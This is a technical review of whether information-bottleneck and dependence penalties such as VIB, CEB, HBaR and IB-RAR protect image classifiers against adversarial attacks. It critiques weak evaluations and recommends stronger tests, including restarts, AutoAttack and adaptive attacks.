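*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders in certified robustness to Euclidean perturbations. These certificates aren't directly comparable with a radius of 8/255 per coordinate. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 2.3/255 in every coordinate.

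### When would a dependence bound help?

A low value of $I(X;Z|Y)$ means that inputs with the same label have nearly the same distribution of representations. To extend this to perturbed inputs, two assumptions are enough:

- **Smoothness:** moving any input by a distance $s$ changes the distribution of $Z$ by at most $Ks$ in total variation.
- **Coverage:** within distance $s$ of every perturbed input, there are unperturbed inputs of the original class that make up at least a share $m$ of that class.

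For a classifier with a noisy representation, these imply

$$\text{adversarial risk} \le \text{ordinary risk} + Ks + \frac1m\sqrt{\tfrac12 I(X;Z|Y)}$$

The argument has three steps:

1. By Pinsker's inequality, the square root bounds the average distance between the representation of an input and the average representation of its class. Inputs making up a share $m$ of the class can't all be more than $1/m$ times that average away.
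2. At least one unperturbed input near the attacked one is therefore close to the class average, and smoothness adds at most $Ks$ for the remaining distance.
3. The error rate on the class-average representation is the ordinary error rate for that class, and it can't rise by more than the total distance.

The penalty can make this bound tighter than the one from smoothness alone. Suppose a class has one input coordinate, spread evenly from 0 to 10, with $K = 0.8$ and an attacker whose radius is 1. Smoothness alone allows the risk to rise by 0.8. If the remaining information is 0.00002 nats, the best choice of $s$ reduces the allowed rise to 0.22 for inputs well away from the two ends.

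The advantage disappears quickly as coordinates are added, because each neighbourhood contains a much smaller share of the class. With two independent coordinates of this kind, and distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the best bound is 0.70. With three it is 1.18, which is worse than smoothness alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Photographs fill that space unevenly, which makes coverage less plausible, since an attacker can move an image in directions where there are no photographs nearby.

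For HSIC, a limit on the RKHS norms could serve as the smoothness assumption, but a limit on the norm of the whole network already restricts the attacker without HSIC. A trainer could also enforce smoothness directly. Korshunova and colleagues suggest combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with curvature regularisation, which penalises rapid changes in the loss gradient near the training images.

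## Does the penalty protect classifiers trained only on clean data?

The penalty may protect classifiers trained only on clean data a little, but much less than the first results suggested. Korshunova and colleagues ran a long sequence of strong attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255. Undefended networks had 0% accuracy. Networks trained with the CEB penalty varied widely from one training run to the next, and the best of them reached 15.8%. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8%, although under a weaker attack.

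Most of the higher robust accuracies reported for dependence penalties come from weaker attacks. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case perturbation, so it helps to look at the results in order from the weakest attack to the strongest.

### One gradient step

Early evidence for VIB came partly from tests with FGSM, a one-step attack. Korshunova and colleagues repeated Alemi and colleagues' MNIST experiment, training ten networks for each penalty weight. All the networks classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM at radii of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, the best VIB networks did much better than undefended ones. This agrees with the original finding, although the best penalty weight was 0.01, not the 0.1 that Alemi and colleagues reported.

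At a radius of 0.5, some VIB networks scored above 10% against FGSM, which is too high to reflect real robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that radius can turn every image the same solid grey. A classifier must then give the same answer for all ten digits, and it will be right about 10% of the time. FGSM therefore missed a stronger attack that doesn't need a gradient.

Later work has continued to rely on FGSM. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, propose LaT-IB, a version of VIB for training data in which some labels are wrong. They argue that it inherits VIB's robustness to attacks and test this with FGSM alone, on CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. These are the results with the cleaner of two sets of labels:

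| FGSM radius | Radius in brightness steps | VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 86.11% | 94.17% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 52.33% | 69.38% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 43.18% | 60.66% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 36.63% | 49.64% |

The last radius, 0.2, is more than six times the usual 8 brightness steps. Adversarial training gave Mądry and colleagues about 46% accuracy at the usual radius, so 49.64% at 0.2 is hard to believe for a network trained without adversarial examples. More likely, one long step in a straight line is a poor attack on a curved loss surface. The comparison with some rival methods is also uneven. When a rival method first corrects the labels and then trains VIB, Huang and colleagues attacked the correcting model too, and trained VIB on its corrupted output.

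A one-step attack can also reveal that a supposedly stronger attack has failed. Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, study networks that compress an image before sending it elsewhere for classification. They compare undefended networks with two kinds of bottleneck, one close to the input and one just before the final layer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was about 85%:

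| Attack | Undefended | Bottleneck near the input | Bottleneck near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 |
| EAD | 85.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| C&W | 87.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| JSMA | 87.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 |

C&W, Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, with no fixed radius. EAD is similar but favours changes to few pixels. JSMA makes large changes to the pixels that matter most to the decision.

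Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks protect better against strong changes to a few important pixels than against faint changes to many, but the small drop in accuracy under C&W is not evidence of robustness. FGSM lowered the deeper bottleneck's accuracy by 39.5 points, so a successful perturbation existed for at least that share of the images. An attack with no limit on distance should also succeed on those images, yet C&W lowered accuracy by only 6.8 points. C&W therefore failed on about a third of the images even though a successful perturbation existed. The cause could be misleading gradients or poor attack settings.

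Furutanpey and colleagues also don't state the FGSM radius, and some of the accuracy losses in their table for undefended networks are larger than the clean accuracy they report. FGSM did less damage to the bottleneck networks than to the undefended one, which is mildly encouraging, but the MNIST result shows that resisting a one-step attack establishes little.

### Many steps from one starting point

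Fischer and Alemi made the boldest early claim, reporting that their CEB models withstood PGD attacks better than adversarially trained models did, with no loss of clean accuracy. This was true both for attacks that limited the change to each pixel and for attacks that limited the Euclidean distance. If the result had held up, the penalty could have replaced adversarial training as the standard defence while using less compute.

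Korshunova and colleagues tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD from a single starting point, the settings that Mądry and colleagues had used. They trained 18-layer residual networks with the CEB penalty and equivalent networks with no defence or regularisation. Some of the undefended networks scored higher than the adversarially trained network's 45.8%, so this test can't support a claim that CEB outperforms adversarial training.

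One possible cause is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein found in a network with very large class scores. If the correct class's score is $m$ points above its rivals', the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, which is 0.007 for a lead of 5 and about $2\times10^{-9}$ for a lead of 20. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works in exact arithmetic. But standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, so the gradient disappears once the lead passes roughly 100. The CW loss avoids this because its slope with respect to the scores of the correct class and its closest rival is 1 or −1 whatever the lead.

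Plots of the loss around test images supported this account for CEB. Korshunova and colleagues found large flat regions, whereas the loss around images in adversarially trained networks typically slopes smoothly. An attacker who starts in a flat region has little gradient to follow, even if a nearby image would be misclassified.

The main results for HBaR and IB-RAR without adversarial training also come from PGD. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Wang and colleagues report 34.85% accuracy for HBaR under 20 steps, compared with 8.57% for ordinary training. Xu and colleagues report 35.86% for IB-RAR under 10 steps, compared with 0.10%. Both differences are large, and Xu and colleagues' attack was at least strong enough to defeat the undefended network almost completely.

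Neither result carries over well to other settings. IB-RAR's figure is for VGG16, and the same method and attack gave only 5.37% with ResNet-18. HBaR's figure is for ResNet-18 with a carefully chosen penalty weight, and it fell to 15.80% when that weight, $\lambda_x$, rose from 0.006 to 0.007. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, HBaR scored 8.33% under 40 steps of PGD, which is better than the 0% of ordinary training but worse than always guessing the same digit.

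The 8.57% for ordinary training is also suspiciously high. Xu and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.00% under an attack with half as many steps of the same size. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but a better attack than the PGD attack used on Wang and colleagues' networks might have lowered their accuracy by several more points.

Xu and colleagues also trained HBaR and VIB themselves, using VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and averaging three runs. Under PGD, CW and a variant of FGSM with momentum, all the penalties did better than ordinary training, and IB-RAR did best. Clean accuracy was 91.93% for HBaR, 91.33% for IB-RAR, 90.52% for VIB and 89.88% for ordinary training. The effect therefore does not depend on one team's code, but both teams' attacks could share the same weakness.

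That weakness is harder to avoid in spiking neural networks, whose units send a pulse when an internal voltage crosses a threshold. A unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. Researchers replace that slope with a smooth approximation, both to train the network and to attack it. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty much like CEB's, except that the network also learns the spread of each class.

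Zha and colleagues report that the penalty improves accuracy under FGSM, 7-step PGD and a similar iterative attack at radii of 4/255 and 8/255. All three attacks follow an approximate gradient, so they may fail because the approximation is poor. Zha and colleagues describe the robustness as a by-product that does not replace adversarial training.

They also tested random noise. With the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.48% to 81.78%. This gain is useful for a sensor that produces noisy images, but it is only weak evidence of protection against attacks, which are a different problem. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on noisy images barely helped against adversarial examples.

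### Restarts

Restarting PGD made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. But if the loss surface is mostly flat with a few slopes leading to wrong answers, the attack's success depends on where it starts.

Suppose that, for every image, a random start has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong answer. The measured robust accuracy then depends almost entirely on the attacker's patience:

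| Number of starts | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

The network is equally vulnerable in all three rows, because a wrong answer is always available.

Korshunova and colleagues saw this pattern in VIB on MNIST. They attacked the networks with the best penalty weight at a radius of 0.2, using 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack was not limited by short steps. As they added restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero. At a radius of 0.1, the VIB networks were less robust than the undefended ones once the attack used enough restarts.

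VIB's large advantage under FGSM on MNIST vanished under PGD with restarts, which is ordinary PGD attempted more times. This is the clearest negative result for any of the penalties. Restarts also substantially lowered the accuracy of VIB and CEB networks on CIFAR-10, though not to zero.

The PGD results for HBaR and IB-RAR may have the same problem. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues describe restarting PGD, and one run per image can't show whether more runs would have lowered the accuracy further.

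### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who knows how a network was trained can use that knowledge. Xu and colleagues deserve credit for trying this. They assumed that the attacker would run PGD on IB-RAR's whole training loss, including the HSIC terms, instead of on cross-entropy alone. For the VGG16 network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, their results were:

| Attack at $r = 8/255$ | Accuracy |
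|---|---|
| None | 91.50% |
| FGSM | 55.92% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 10 steps | 35.86% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 31.37% |
| PGD on the training loss, 100 steps | 22.64% |
| PGD on the training loss, 10 steps | 15.38% |

The adaptive attack cut IB-RAR's main reported accuracy by more than half, so this network's accuracy under attack is at most 15.38%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that IB-RAR is robust to the attack, because it still does better than ordinary training.

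The last two rows also give a reason to expect the true figure to be lower. An attacker with 100 steps can always stop after 10, so a well-run longer attack can't do worse than a shorter one. Here the longer attack did worse by more than 7 points, so it had not found the most damaging perturbations. Perhaps its later steps raised the HSIC terms, which need not produce a wrong answer. HSIC is computed over the whole batch, so the attack on each image is also influenced by the other images.

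A natural next attack would drop the HSIC terms and directly reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. Since these penalties work on the representation, another attack could look for a small change to an image that makes its representation resemble that of an image from another class.

Furutanpey and colleagues ran an attack of this second kind on MNIST. It was originally a way to make an autoencoder reconstruct the wrong picture, and they used it to push images towards the digit 1. About 1,000 of the 10,000 test images really are 1s, so a count well above 1,000 indicates that the attack is working:

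| Network | Images classified as 1, undefended | Images classified as 1, deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 927 | 1,802 |
| ResNet-50 | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 448 | 1,641 |

The attack reached its target more often in the bottleneck networks in all three comparisons. Overall accuracy under attack was also lower in two of them. For ResNet-18, it was 52.26% with the bottleneck and 61.60% without. The experiment was small and used an easy dataset, but it is a useful warning because the same type of bottleneck had looked far better than no defence under all four attacks aimed at the label.

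### Combining strong attacks

Korshunova and colleagues' last test on CIFAR-10 dealt with several of these problems together. They ran three attacks in order:

1. AutoPGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
2. AutoPGD on the difference of logits ratio, with 5 restarts of 100 steps. This loss divides the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing.
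3. MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes instead of any wrong answer, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

An image that survives all three has withstood at least 3,000 gradient steps, compared with 20 in the earlier test. Some of the undefended networks had outscored an adversarially trained network under the 20-step attack, but all of them now scored zero.

Some CEB networks stayed above zero. Korshunova and colleagues trained ten for each penalty weight, changing only the random seed, and the results varied widely. The best, with $\rho = 2$, reached 15.8%. Some were clearly better than the undefended networks, so the penalty may provide a little real robustness, but Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck models improve on an undefended baseline.

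The 15.8% is the best result from many training runs, so someone who trains a single CEB network should expect a lower figure. Korshunova and colleagues also left out runs in which training collapsed to chance accuracy, mostly those with the strongest penalty. They suggest that the variation between seeds could come from unlucky starting weights or from the difficulty of training with a bottleneck. Part of it could also come from the attack, which may have missed more weaknesses in some networks than in others because of unreliable gradients.

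The attack sequence uses AutoPGD from AutoAttack but omits the gradient-free Square Attack, which would be the most useful component for testing networks with flat loss surfaces. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the networks might also be more robust at smaller radii, after examining the loss around individual images and finding that the nearest misclassified points sometimes lay well inside the 8/255 limit but not right beside the original.

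Wang and colleagues did use AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, to test HBaR without adversarial training. This makes their comparison better protected against gradient obfuscation than their PGD results. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four penalties and plotted accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of radii, along with PGD at various numbers of steps and CW at various strengths. HBaR did best overall, and it had the highest clean accuracy of the four:

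| Method | Penalises | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HBaR | Dependence between input and every layer | 95.27% |
| XIC | Dependence between input and the classifier's errors | 92.93% |
| VIB | Information about the input in one noisy layer | 92.35% |
| Stage-wise HSIC bottleneck | Dependence between input and each layer, without backpropagation | 59.18% |

However, the competing methods were weak defences. Greenfeld and Shalit designed XIC for changes in the distribution of inputs, and Ma and colleagues designed the stage-wise method as an alternative to backpropagation. Only VIB had an earlier claim to resist attacks, and that claim had not held up well against attacks with restarts. HBaR's lead over these methods is therefore little evidence of how much protection it gives.

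Wang and colleagues describe HBaR's robustness gain without adversarial examples as "modest", list it as a limitation, and warn that the method may fail against new attacks. Their tables for clean training use PGD, so the 34.85% figure comes from the less demanding test. Testing HBaR next against an attack that adds many restarts, or one that targets its representations, would be more useful than another comparison with VIB.

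### Text and image backgrounds

Attacks on text replace or add words, so they have no radius in the usual sense. InfoBERT's evaluation includes Adversarial NLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier language models. Doing well on it is valuable because the sentences are hard and natural. But they were written before InfoBERT existed, so they can't reveal the mistakes an attacker might find by querying InfoBERT itself.

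InfoBERT's results are also difficult to credit to reduced dependence. The method combines its compression term, which discards information, with a second term that preserves information by increasing the mutual information between selected word representations and the representation of the whole sentence. A gain from using both terms does not show which one helped.

Tests can also restrict which parts of an image the attacker can change. Miklautz and colleagues designed H-SPLID to make a classifier rely on the relevant part of an image, and they tested it against changes to irrelevant parts such as the background. Ignoring the background helps a classifier if attackers can alter only the background, but an attacker who can alter every pixel would change the object instead.

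### What a convincing test would include

Each of the evaluations on images leaves out at least one attack that could change its conclusion:

| Study | Strongest attack without adversarial training | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | FGSM | Any iterative attack |
| Furutanpey and colleagues | C&W, EAD and JSMA | PGD and AutoAttack |
| Zha and colleagues | 7-step PGD | AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack |
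| Xu and colleagues | PGD on the training loss | AutoAttack and restarts |
| Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack | An attack designed for HBaR |
| Korshunova and colleagues | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted with restarts | A gradient-free attack |

An evaluation should first strengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling. It should plot accuracy against the number of steps and restarts, and use at least one loss based on gaps between class scores. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so that a longer attack that does worse, like the one on IB-RAR, cannot raise the reported accuracy.

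Two further checks take little effort. An attack that fails either one is too weak to test a defence, though passing both doesn't prove that it is strong. First, the attack used on the defended network should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about 0%. Second, it should reduce every network's accuracy to chance once the radius reaches 0.5, because it can then turn any image solid grey.

The next check is to use attacks that don't rely on the defended network's gradients, such as Square Attack or perturbations crafted on an undefended network. If the perturbations from the undefended network do more damage than a direct attack, the defended network's gradients are misleading. Passing all these checks is still weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a determined attempt to break the particular defence, as Popovic and colleagues' criticism of the usual warning signs implies.

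Networks that use noise at test time, as VIB can, need special care. The attacker should follow the gradient of the loss for the averaged class probabilities:

$$\nabla_x\Big[-\log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} q\big(y\,|\,\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\epsilon_s\big)\Big]$$

The number of draws, $N$, matters because PGD uses the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. Suppose that the true value for one pixel is 0.1, and that noise makes single-draw estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and average out in the usual way, the attacker gets the sign right this often:

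| Draws averaged | Correct sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 12 | 64% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

With one draw of the noise, the attack is barely better than changing each pixel in a random direction. The 12 draws that Korshunova and colleagues used for predictions would not improve it much. More draws take little extra compute in VIB because the noise enters after the encoder and only one linear layer follows. The attacker can run the encoder once, average the gradient at the representation over hundreds of draws, and backpropagate that average to the pixels in a single pass.

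Noise can also make a network look worse than it is. If noise alone makes a network give a wrong answer 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 restarts and counts any error as a success will appear to defeat 63% of images without finding any harmful perturbation. Choosing the final perturbation first and then measuring accuracy on fresh draws of the noise avoids this problem. Testing the network with its noise switched off also avoids it, but evaluates a different classifier.

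Finally, the results should cover several seeds and include the runs that collapsed. CEB's range on CIFAR-10, from failed training to 15.8% accuracy under strong attacks, is more informative than its best result, because a user cannot know before training a network where in that range it will fall. The penalty weights should also be fixed before the final attacks. HBaR's accuracy under PGD more than halved after a small change in one weight, so a weight tuned against a weak attack may simply be the one that best obstructs that attack.

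## Does the penalty improve adversarial training?

The penalty usually improves adversarial training, but only slightly. Wang and colleagues added HBaR's HSIC terms to three kinds of adversarial training, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 12 comparisons. The average gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.6 percentage points. Larger networks, robust teachers and extra training images all give gains several times as large.

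Small gains from the penalty are easier to trust with adversarial training than with training on clean images, because adversarially trained networks rarely have the flat loss surfaces that make gradient-based attacks fail.

### HBaR with PGD training, TRADES and MART

Each accuracy below is the average of five runs under AutoAttack, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. LeNet is a small network, ResNet-18 is medium-sized and WideResNet-28-10 is much larger.

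| Dataset and network | Training | Without HBaR | With HBaR | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 86.62% | 91.57% | 4.95 | +0.26 |
| | TRADES | 89.66% | 89.99% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| | MART | 88.36% | 89.99% | 1.63 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.42% | 44.46% | 1.04 | +1.02 |
| | TRADES | 49.38% | 49.43% | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| | MART | 47.97% | 48.21% | 0.24 | +0.29 |
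| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 47.25% | 47.60% | 0.35 | +1.28 |
| | TRADES | 52.71% | 53.53% | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| | MART | 45.48% | 46.99% | 1.51 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 20.91% | 21.61% | 0.70 | +3.93 |
| | TRADES | 26.91% | 27.46% | 0.55 | +0.26 |
| | MART | 25.09% | 25.21% | 0.12 | +0.51 |

Most of these gains are larger than the variation between training runs. The standard deviations under AutoAttack range from about 0.06 to 0.18 points, and six of the nine CIFAR gains are more than twice the larger of the two standard deviations. The exceptions are TRADES and MART with ResNet-18, and MART on CIFAR-100. TRADES with ResNet-18 gains 0.05 points, which is smaller than either standard deviation and effectively zero.

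Repeated runs don't account for every source of error, though, because all the networks are tested on the same 10,000 images, and a different set would give a slightly different gap. If two networks have similar robust accuracy but one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the attacked images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points, and several of the CIFAR gains are no larger than that.

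In all four groups, HBaR improved the weakest baseline the most. On MNIST, it added 4.95 points to PGD training, which had the lowest robust accuracy, and 0.33 to TRADES, which had the highest. The biggest CIFAR gain was 1.51 points, for the WideResNet with MART. That baseline looks poorly trained, since it scored 45.48% while the smaller ResNet-18 with MART scored 47.97%. This pattern suggests that HBaR partly compensates for weaknesses in the baselines that better training could also fix.

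The rise in clean accuracy is an advantage, since defences often lower it. But it can also raise robust accuracy, because a network that classifies more clean images correctly has more images that could survive an attack. On CIFAR-100 with PGD training, 34.9% of the correctly classified images survived AutoAttack without HBaR (20.91/59.91) and 33.9% with it (21.61/63.84), so robust accuracy rose only because clean accuracy rose by almost four points. The surviving share also fell slightly for the WideResNet with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and with MART on CIFAR-100. If the penalty worked by making predictions less sensitive to perturbations, this share should have risen.

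### When AutoAttack is weaker than one of its rivals

One pair of results in Wang and colleagues' tables is suspicious because accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with the CW loss. For ResNet-18 with PGD training on CIFAR-10, the two figures are 43.42% and 41.17%. Adding HBaR raises them to 44.46% and 41.80%.

It is very unusual for a CW attack to be stronger than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack is stronger in every other row of the tables. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four of AutoAttack's attacks, and one of them uses the difference of logits ratio, which is closely related to the CW loss. The result is still possible because AutoAttack doesn't include this exact CW attack.

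The CW figure is also odd. Replacing 20-step PGD with the CW attack lowers this network's accuracy by 6.4 points, but lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points for the WideResNet with the same kind of training. The two columns may come from different attack settings or different saved versions of the network, or AutoAttack may have run incorrectly.

At face value, the CW results mean that true robust accuracy is at most 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, a difference of 0.63 points instead of 1.04. Whatever caused the anomaly probably affected both networks, so the comparison between them may still be fair. But the two attacks' results differ by 2.25 points for one network and 2.66 for the other, which is more than any gain from HBaR on CIFAR. Someone would need to rerun the evaluation before relying on a one-point improvement for this network.

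### The penalty and the label term separately

Wang and colleagues also trained networks with only one of HBaR's two terms. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| HSIC terms added | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, WideResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.62% | 52.71% |
| Label term only | 88.21% | 51.50% |
| Dependence penalty only | 90.95% | 45.33% |
| Both | 91.57% | 53.53% |

The caption for the MNIST results names TRADES, but the figures match HBaR with PGD training, so the table uses the PGD baseline.

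On MNIST, the dependence penalty alone provides 4.33 of the 4.95 points gained, which is the best evidence that the penalty itself can help adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone lowers robust accuracy by more than seven points and clean accuracy from 85.66% to 80.19%. The label term alone also does some harm. The two terms together bring a small improvement, but no share of it can sensibly be assigned to the penalty.

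The gain also depends on tuning. Wang and colleagues added HBaR to TRADES on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of nonzero weights for HBaR's two terms. Robust accuracy was 53.53%, 53.40%, 52.78% and 52.66%, against 52.71% for TRADES alone, so two of the four settings made almost no difference. They chose HBaR's weights by performance on a validation set but kept the strength of TRADES's own penalty at 5. A fairer comparison would have tried as many values for that penalty.

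### Other teams' results for HBaR

Kuang, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, compared HBaR with other defences on a version of ResNet-18. They tested each network twice, once at its best point in training and once at the end. This matters because of robust overfitting: late in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often falls even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack were:

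| Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.73% | 41.58% |
| TRADES | 49.58% | 47.02% |
| CEB | 48.87% | 45.85% |
| HBaR | 49.77% | 48.64% |

HBaR's lead over TRADES is 1.62 points at the end of training but only 0.19 at the best checkpoint. Most of the benefit is therefore protection from robust overfitting. Stopping training earlier provides much of the same protection, since TRADES at its best checkpoint is more robust than HBaR at the end of training.

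Kuang and colleagues do not specify which kind of adversarial training they combined with HBaR. If it was PGD training, the gain attributable to the penalty is larger, at 2.04 percentage points when measured at the best point. They chose the best point by accuracy on attacked test images, which slightly inflates the results for every method.

Takahashi and colleagues report 49.75% robust accuracy for both HBaR and TRADES on CIFAR-10, but HBaR has higher clean accuracy, at 85.07% against 83.51%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy at 25.48%, followed by HBaR at 25.25% and TRADES at 24.94%. Kuang and colleagues found a bigger difference between HBaR and TRADES on CIFAR-100, with HBaR 1.35 points ahead at the best point.

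For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, three teams measured HBaR's advantage over TRADES at 0.05, 0.19 and 0.00 points. These results agree well, and they mean that a user who already trains this network with TRADES would gain little robustness from HBaR.

HBaR did somewhat better than TRADES under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Kuang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 queries per image, and HBaR scored 56.62% against 54.74% for TRADES. Both scores are higher than those under AutoAttack, as one would expect if gradients give the attacker useful directions. Because Square Attack is weaker, these scores are less informative about worst-case robustness.

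### IB-RAR and its baselines

Xu and colleagues report larger gains from IB-RAR, which combines HSIC terms with a channel filter. They tested each network with five attacks, but not AutoAttack, and averaged three runs. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the average gain over all attacks and all three kinds of adversarial training was 3.07 points.

An average over attacks is not a measure of robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks, before and after adding IB-RAR:

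| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 37.80% → 41.83% | 38.28% → 41.81% | 37.58% → 41.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.26% → 42.74% | 42.59% → 42.74% | 41.62% → 45.01% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 9.74% → 14.85% | 10.42% → 16.61% | 11.73% → 17.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 13.76% → 14.08% | 13.73% → 14.19% | 13.06% → 13.36% |

IB-RAR does better in every comparison, and for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 the gain is larger by this stricter measure, at about four points. But the baselines are weak. Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet classified 39.88% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and 9.74% under 10-step PGD. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same dataset and got 59.91% and 26.05%. Even Xu and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 network with IB-RAR reached only 23.44% under 10-step PGD, below Wang and colleagues' network,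 which was trained without a penalty.

The training settings may explain the weak baselines. Xu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with a weight decay of 0.01, which is 20 times the value Kuang and colleagues used. Weight decay this strong could keep the weights too small for the network to fit the data, and the HSIC terms might counteract that effect. A gain produced this way would be weak evidence that the penalty helps a well-tuned network.

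The CW attack also failed on ResNet-18. After PGD training, the network's accuracy was 75.05% on clean images, 74.09% under CW and 45.21% under PGD. Including CW in an average over attacks makes little sense for that network.

Xu and colleagues' attack on the full training loss cut IB-RAR's accuracy by more than half after clean training, but it was no stronger than ordinary PGD after adversarial training. For VGG16 with PGD training and IB-RAR, accuracy was 45.60% under 100 steps of this attack and 44.60% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD. Increasing ordinary PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The network therefore shows less sign of obfuscation than the one trained on clean images, and its 2.59-point lead over plain PGD training under that attack is probably real for this recipe.

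It is unknown how much of that lead comes from the dependence penalty. Xu and colleagues separated the HSIC terms from the filter only in networks trained on clean images, where adding the filter raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 12.39% to 35.86%. Since that effect is so large, the filter could also account for much of the gain in adversarial training. The paper's inconsistent weights also make the experiment harder to repeat. It recommends giving the penalty a tenth of the label term's weight, but the values it lists for its main results are the other way round.

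### Learning from a robust teacher

Kuang and colleagues' own method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD), trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" that has already had adversarial training. The student fits the teacher's soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher gives to every class, on both clean and attacked images. It also matches the teacher's internal features, and an attention module determines which of the teacher's layers guide which of the student's.

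The link to the information bottleneck is the feature term. Kuang and colleagues derive it as a bound on

$$I(X;Z|T) = I(X;Z) - I(T;Z)$$

where $T$ stands for the teacher's features. As in CEB, which has the label in place of $T$, fixed Gaussian noise turns the bound into a squared distance, here between the student's features and the teacher's.

However, lowering $I(X;Z|T)$ need not reduce the student's dependence on the input. If the teacher gives every image a different set of features, then $T$ already identifies the image, and $I(X;Z|T)$ is zero for every student. A student that copied such a teacher exactly would have a feature distance of zero and would retain all the information about the image in the teacher's features. The term trains the student to match the teacher, so whether it compresses the student's representation depends on the teacher.

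Kuang and colleagues' ablations on CIFAR-10 show where the robustness comes from. The student is again ResNet-18, and the accuracies are under AutoAttack:

| Labels for the student | Feature matching | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher's soft labels | Yes | 86.38% | 43.79% |
| True labels | Yes | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Robust teacher's soft labels | No | 83.37% | 51.48% |
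| Robust teacher's soft labels | Yes | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Switching from true labels to the robust teacher's soft labels adds 3.76 points. Feature matching, the part that stands in for a dependence penalty, adds 0.63. Without feature matching, the method performs almost the same as RSLAD, an earlier technique that also uses a robust teacher's soft labels and scored 51.52%.

With a smaller teacher, feature matching raised the student's accuracy by 0.83 points, from 50.63% to 51.46%. But a separate comparison of teachers gives 50.52% for what appears to be the same pairing of networks. Unless the teachers differed, the same setup produced both 51.46% and 50.52%, a difference larger than the gain from feature matching. Kuang and colleagues report no standard deviations, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.63 points would remain if the experiment were repeated.

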